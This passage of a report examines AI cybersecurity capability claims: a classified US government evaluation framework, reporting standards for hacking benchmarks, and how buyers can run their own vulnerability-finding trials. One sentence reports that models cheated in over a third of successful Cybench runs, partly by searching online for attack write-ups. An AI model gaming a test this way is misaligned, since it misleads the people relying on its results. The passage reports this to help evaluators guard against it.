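The NSA's director decides which models are covered. The government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a period before public release, but the order's wording puts it earlier. Under the order, officials could have examined a model such as Mythos Preview before the Glasswing partners did.

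The order doesn't tell developers how to test their models or how to describe the results to customers, and it rules out mandatory licensing, although news reports, including one by Constantin, called the work due in August "testing standards".

A White House official said the framework was finished on time, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) describes it as recently completed, while Forlini calls it a draft and says it was unclear whether it was final. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) later reported that the White House had finalised it in August.

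The administration gave the public very little information. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reported on 12 August that the administration had not said which models were likely to be covered or when testing would start. Two weeks later, the NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Outsiders also can't tell whether the classified benchmark was ready by the deadline, because the official's statement was about the framework.

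Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, as it does for private benchmarks, but hiding the rules for taking part is harder to justify. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling", and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needs the framework while it works on AI legislation. The dispute had reached the courts by early September, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

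The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, including one run by MITRE, because they don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Bringing in the centres would add time and cost, but it would give the government's results an independence from developers that few outside tests have.

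Even a well-run classified test would do little to help customers. If a developer announced that its model was "covered", buyers would learn that the NSA considered it good at hacking, but not which tasks it had solved or how often. The label could easily become another advertisement that outsiders can't check. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the standards agency launched a platform in July that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. That platform isn't the classified test that the order called for.

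### Has a regulator acted over a cyber score?

It is unconfirmed whether any regulator has acted against a developer over a published cyber capability score. Agencies often investigate in private, so any such action may not be public. The Workado, Evolv and Presto cases show that US agencies will challenge exaggerated claims about AI, but none of them involved a hacking benchmark or a developer of leading models. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June in response to danger, not exaggerated claims.

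The newest American commitment is voluntary too. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, along with OpenAI's president, signed an accord with Trump that calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator at each company. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The auditor would check whether a company's safety controls work, but not the benchmark scores on its sales pages. However, if a company advertised its compliance and then broke the promise, the FTC could act against it under the same rule it applied to Workado.

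## How can a buyer check a published claim?

Buyers can't count on a regulator to correct a cybersecurity score before they sign a contract, so they have to check it themselves. An hour of careful reading can show whether two published scores are comparable, but a company needs to run a trial to find out which product works better on its own software.

### What should a claim state?

Researchers have written several lists of what a test report should include. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote one, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for tests of chemical and biological dangers, but think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. They took advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The list includes the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of tasks and runs, and a measure of uncertainty.

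Berriche and colleagues, whose audit showed how much settings can change a score, also want testers to report when they ran a test and how many answers the grader couldn't read. Across the eight benchmarks they audited, they couldn't reproduce 44 of 72 settings from the documentation alone. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), adds the tester's conflicts of interest to the list of things to report.

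The table combines these proposals. It also covers rule-breaking runs and the product on sale, which matter especially for hacking agents. The answers in the second column are invented.

| What the claim should state | An answer that is specific enough |
|---|---|
| Exact model and date | The version released on 14 September, tested on 20 September |
| Harness | Our public command-line agent, version 2.1, with a debugger |
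| Attempts | One per task, with no reruns |
| Time and cost | At most two hours and $50 per task |
| Defences and safeguards | The target's standard defences on, the model's refusal filters off |
| Number of tasks | All 800 tasks in the benchmark |
| Result and uncertainty | 120 solved, or 15% (95% interval: 13% to 18%) |
| Who ran it | We did, and a laboratory we paid checked the transcripts |
| Rejected runs | 11 runs broke the rules and 3 crashed; all 14 count as failures |
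| Product on sale | The same model with its filters on, which block most of these tasks |

The last row is easy to overlook. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) noted in June that Claude Fable 5 was designed to switch to the older Opus 4.8 for security tasks. A customer who bought Fable 5 for security work would therefore have got Opus 4.8's results, and a published score would have reflected this only if the tester had left automatic switching enabled.

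Most published results leave out many of the facts in the table. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results from across AI and found that 96.5% of the distinct entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Tests of agents need the most explanation, yet every entry for them lacked the test's plan and its limits. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none. The collection is largely automated, so it may miss details in the footnotes of a system card.

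A second source would help, but 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 shows that better reporting is possible. It gives 95% intervals and explains its methods in appendices. Governments are also working on common guidance. In January 2026, NIST invited comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, partly to help organisations that buy AI. The AAIMES Network, an international group of government institutes, followed in July with its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which gives step-by-step advice on tests that use automatic grading.

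A missing fact doesn't make a score false, but the buyer can't compare that score with another until the vendor supplies it.

### Did GLM-5.2 beat Mythos?

Critics' tests need the same scrutiny as companies' own. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested how well models find a common flaw in web applications that lets users open other people's records, for instance by changing a number in the page's address. Semgrep's reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws in four codebases. Mythos, running inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, found 20 of them, or 13.9%. The downloadable model GLM-5.2 found 16.0%, and Semgrep called it "more accurate and more thorough".

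The costs in the same post suggest that GLM-5.2's percentage was calculated from a total of 119 flaws, not 144. Semgrep reports that GLM-5.2 cost $4.29 per run and $0.23 per real flaw, which implies about 19 flaws, and 19 is 16.0% of 119 but only 13.2% of 144. The percentages for eight of the 14 other models also correspond to a whole number of flaws out of 119 but not out of 144. If Semgrep did use two different totals, GLM-5.2 found one flaw fewer than Mythos.

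Semgrep also discloses that Mythos was graded by an AI judge and the other models by a fixed matching rule. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. Semgrep sensibly advises buyers to ask for recall, the number of real flaws behind it, and the matching rule, and this advice applies to its own post too.

### A trial with 60 flaws

A buyer can't tell from even a complete report how well a product will do on the buyer's own code. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) describes a comparison of 11 models on code for Android apps, connected devices and blockchains. No model was reliably better than the rest across these types of code.

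Suppose a payments company wants to choose between two products, A and B. Its engineers put together 60 flaws from three sources:

- 20 flaws that the company has already fixed, in old versions of its private code
- 20 flaws that an engineer plants in its current private code
- 20 flaws in open-source libraries it uses, all disclosed after the training data of both products' models ended

The old flaws may be easier to find than the ones the company missed, because its existing methods caught them. Planted flaws can look artificial, but the US defence research agency DARPA used them in its AI Cyber Challenge. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* reports that the finalists' systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%. They also found 18 real flaws that weren't part of the competition.

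The library flaws avoid contamination, but a model could look them up online, so the company must cut off web access during the test. It should also delete the code's change history, where a model could read the fix. CrowdStrike reports that the security firm Dreadnode found cheating in more than a third of the successful runs on Cybench, including by models that searched for write-ups of the attacks.

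Each product gets the same code, the same deadline and $300 of usage. Product A's $300 goes to one thorough search with an expensive model, and Product B's goes to ten runs of a cheap one. An engineer who won't take part in the review then removes the product names, puts the reports into one format and shuffles them. Two other engineers decide which findings are real, without knowing which product reported them or which flaws were planted, and record how long each check takes.

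The results below are invented. They assume that checking a finding takes 30 minutes and that an hour of staff time costs $100.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings to check | 40 | 200 |
| Flaws found from the set of 60 | 20 | 24 |
| Real flaws nobody had known about | 4 | 6 |
| Usage cost | $300 | $300 |
| Usage cost per confirmed flaw | $12.50 | $10.00 |
| Staff cost of checking | $2,000 | $10,000 |
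| Full cost per confirmed flaw | $96 | $343 |

If U is the usage cost, N the number of findings, t the hours needed to check each one, w the hourly cost of staff and C the number of distinct confirmed flaws, then

full cost per confirmed flaw = (U + N × t × w) / C

Product A costs less per flaw once the company counts its engineers' time. Product B found more flaws at a lower usage cost, but the engineers had to read 170 of its reports that led to no new confirmed flaw, compared with 16 of A's. B would be cheaper per flaw only if checking a report cost less than 50 cents, the cost of 18 seconds of an engineer's time.

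The company should also look at recall, because a product that reports one obvious flaw and stops could have the lowest cost per flaw. B's six extra flaws cost the company $8,000 more, or about $1,333 each, which could be a good price for a payments company if criminals would have used one of them. But a test of this size can't show that B has better recall. By the Wilson formula, 20 of 60 is consistent with a true rate of 23% to 46%, and 24 of 60 with 29% to 53%.

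The company should also run each product a second time to see whether it reports the same flaws. If one product takes much longer to set up or guide, the company should count those hours. Axios reports that vendors consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models' work. A team that mainly investigates alerts would need a different trial, such as one using recordings of past intrusions.

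### What review time does to real prices

In Echo's comparison, which Mitchell reported, the search with Mythos cost $281 more than the one with GLM-5.3. If each finding costs $50 to check, six extra false alarms from GLM-5.3 would cancel out the saving from using it. At that rate, checking all 446 of the models' findings by hand would have cost $22,300, while the three searches cost $355.

Published figures from Semgrep's June test show how a ranking can reverse when the cost of checking findings is included. Semgrep compared its own product with two other ways of using the same model, Opus 4.8, and reported the usage cost per real flaw. A buyer can add the cost of checking by dividing the $50 for each check by the share of findings that are real, because if half of a product's findings are real, finding each real flaw takes two checks on average.

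| Way of using Opus 4.8 | Share of findings that are real | Usage cost per real flaw | With $50 per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep's product | 69.4% | $0.62 | $72.67 |
| A plain prompt | 71.4% | $0.77 | $70.80 |
| Claude Security | 63.6% | $72.55 | $151.17 |

Semgrep's product is the cheapest on usage alone, but the plain prompt is the cheapest once the cost of checking is included. The difference of less than $2 is too small to matter. Including checking has a larger effect on Claude Security, which goes from costing over 100 times as much as Semgrep's product to about twice as much. Semgrep's product also found 43.5% of the known flaws, compared with 12.6% for the plain prompt, which for most buyers would be a much better reason to choose it than price.

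### Options for buyers who can't run a trial

A small company may not have spare engineers or 60 suitable flaws. It could look at tests that use private questions, such as BB Arena. BB Arena runs every model in the same harness, and counts a success only if its checker detected the attack and the model's log contains the matching proof. It also publishes costs. Claude Opus 5 solved 22 of the 100 exercises at $41.97 each, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 at $1.59 each.

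BB Arena ranks only 20 of the 31 configurations it tested, because safety refusals stopped the other 11 in more than ten exercises each. Buyers can't use the ranking to compare GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, since it scores neither. The exercises cover only attacks on websites and web services. BB Arena also has a conflict of interest because it offers similar exercises for training AI. A developer that bought them might improve its model's score more than the model's general ability. A government test with secret questions would avoid that conflict, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST's new programme will start with models that interpret images.

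Companies in the same industry could share a trial. The British government's hackathons, in which nine public organisations took part, show that this can work. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method that such a group could use to design its own tests. The group could also borrow tasks from CyberSOCEval, an open-source set of tests that CrowdStrike and Meta built around the work of security teams, though models may already have trained on those tasks.

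The main obstacle is trust, because few banks would want to show competitors code that may contain unfixed flaws. A trial on harmless sample code would avoid this problem, but the results would be less relevant to any one bank. Some software licences also forbid customers from publishing benchmark results.

The easiest check is to ask maintainers who have received the product's bug reports. *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), from ISRG, the non-profit behind the free web-certificate service Let's Encrypt, reports that AI tools in general have improved. In 2025, there was a good chance that most AI bug reports to an open-source project were worthless. In 2026, each one probably describes a real bug, although the tools still often misjudge how serious or exploitable it is.

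Maintainers know whether a report was useful, but usually not what it cost to produce or which flaws the product missed. Vendors also tend to suggest their most satisfied contacts. A buyer who asked only Mozilla about Mythos in May would have heard a very different account from one who asked only curl. A buyer should choose some of the maintainers itself, and ask how many reports they received, how many they confirmed, and how much time they spent on the rest.

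### What developers could publish

Buyers could skip much of this work if developers published transcripts. As Berriche and colleagues point out, anyone with the raw outputs can apply a different scoring rule without running the model again. ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI, already publishes models' outputs, costs, durations and scores for each task in some of its public tests.

Transcripts of hacking tests may contain working exploits, so developers can't publish all of them. The risk is lower for a benchmark such as ExploitBench, because Google has already fixed every flaw it uses. For more sensitive tests, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

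Developers could also register their tests in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a research project that did this. On 25 March 2026 the researchers registered their datasets, 11 test configurations, rules for excluding results, and criteria for which future models they would test. They ran the tests on six models that came out later, so they couldn't choose the settings that gave the result they wanted.

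Before training its next model, a developer could register ten benchmarks, with the harness and number of attempts for each, and then publish all ten results. This would prevent it from running ten tests and reporting only the three in which its model came out ahead. It could still choose benchmarks that suit its models, so it would be better for an outside body to draw up the list. Reuel and colleagues found no link to an advance registration for any of the 635 benchmarks in their collection.

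Registration doesn't prevent a developer from repeating a test until it gets a good score. To reveal repeated runs, the developer could post a hash for each one, as Anthropic does for unpublished flaws. Each hash would be calculated from the run's transcript and the previous run's hash, so deleting or changing one run would alter every later hash. If a developer reported three runs when its public record contained five, outsiders would see that two were missing. They still couldn't detect a run that the developer never recorded, unless an outside tester controlled the computers.
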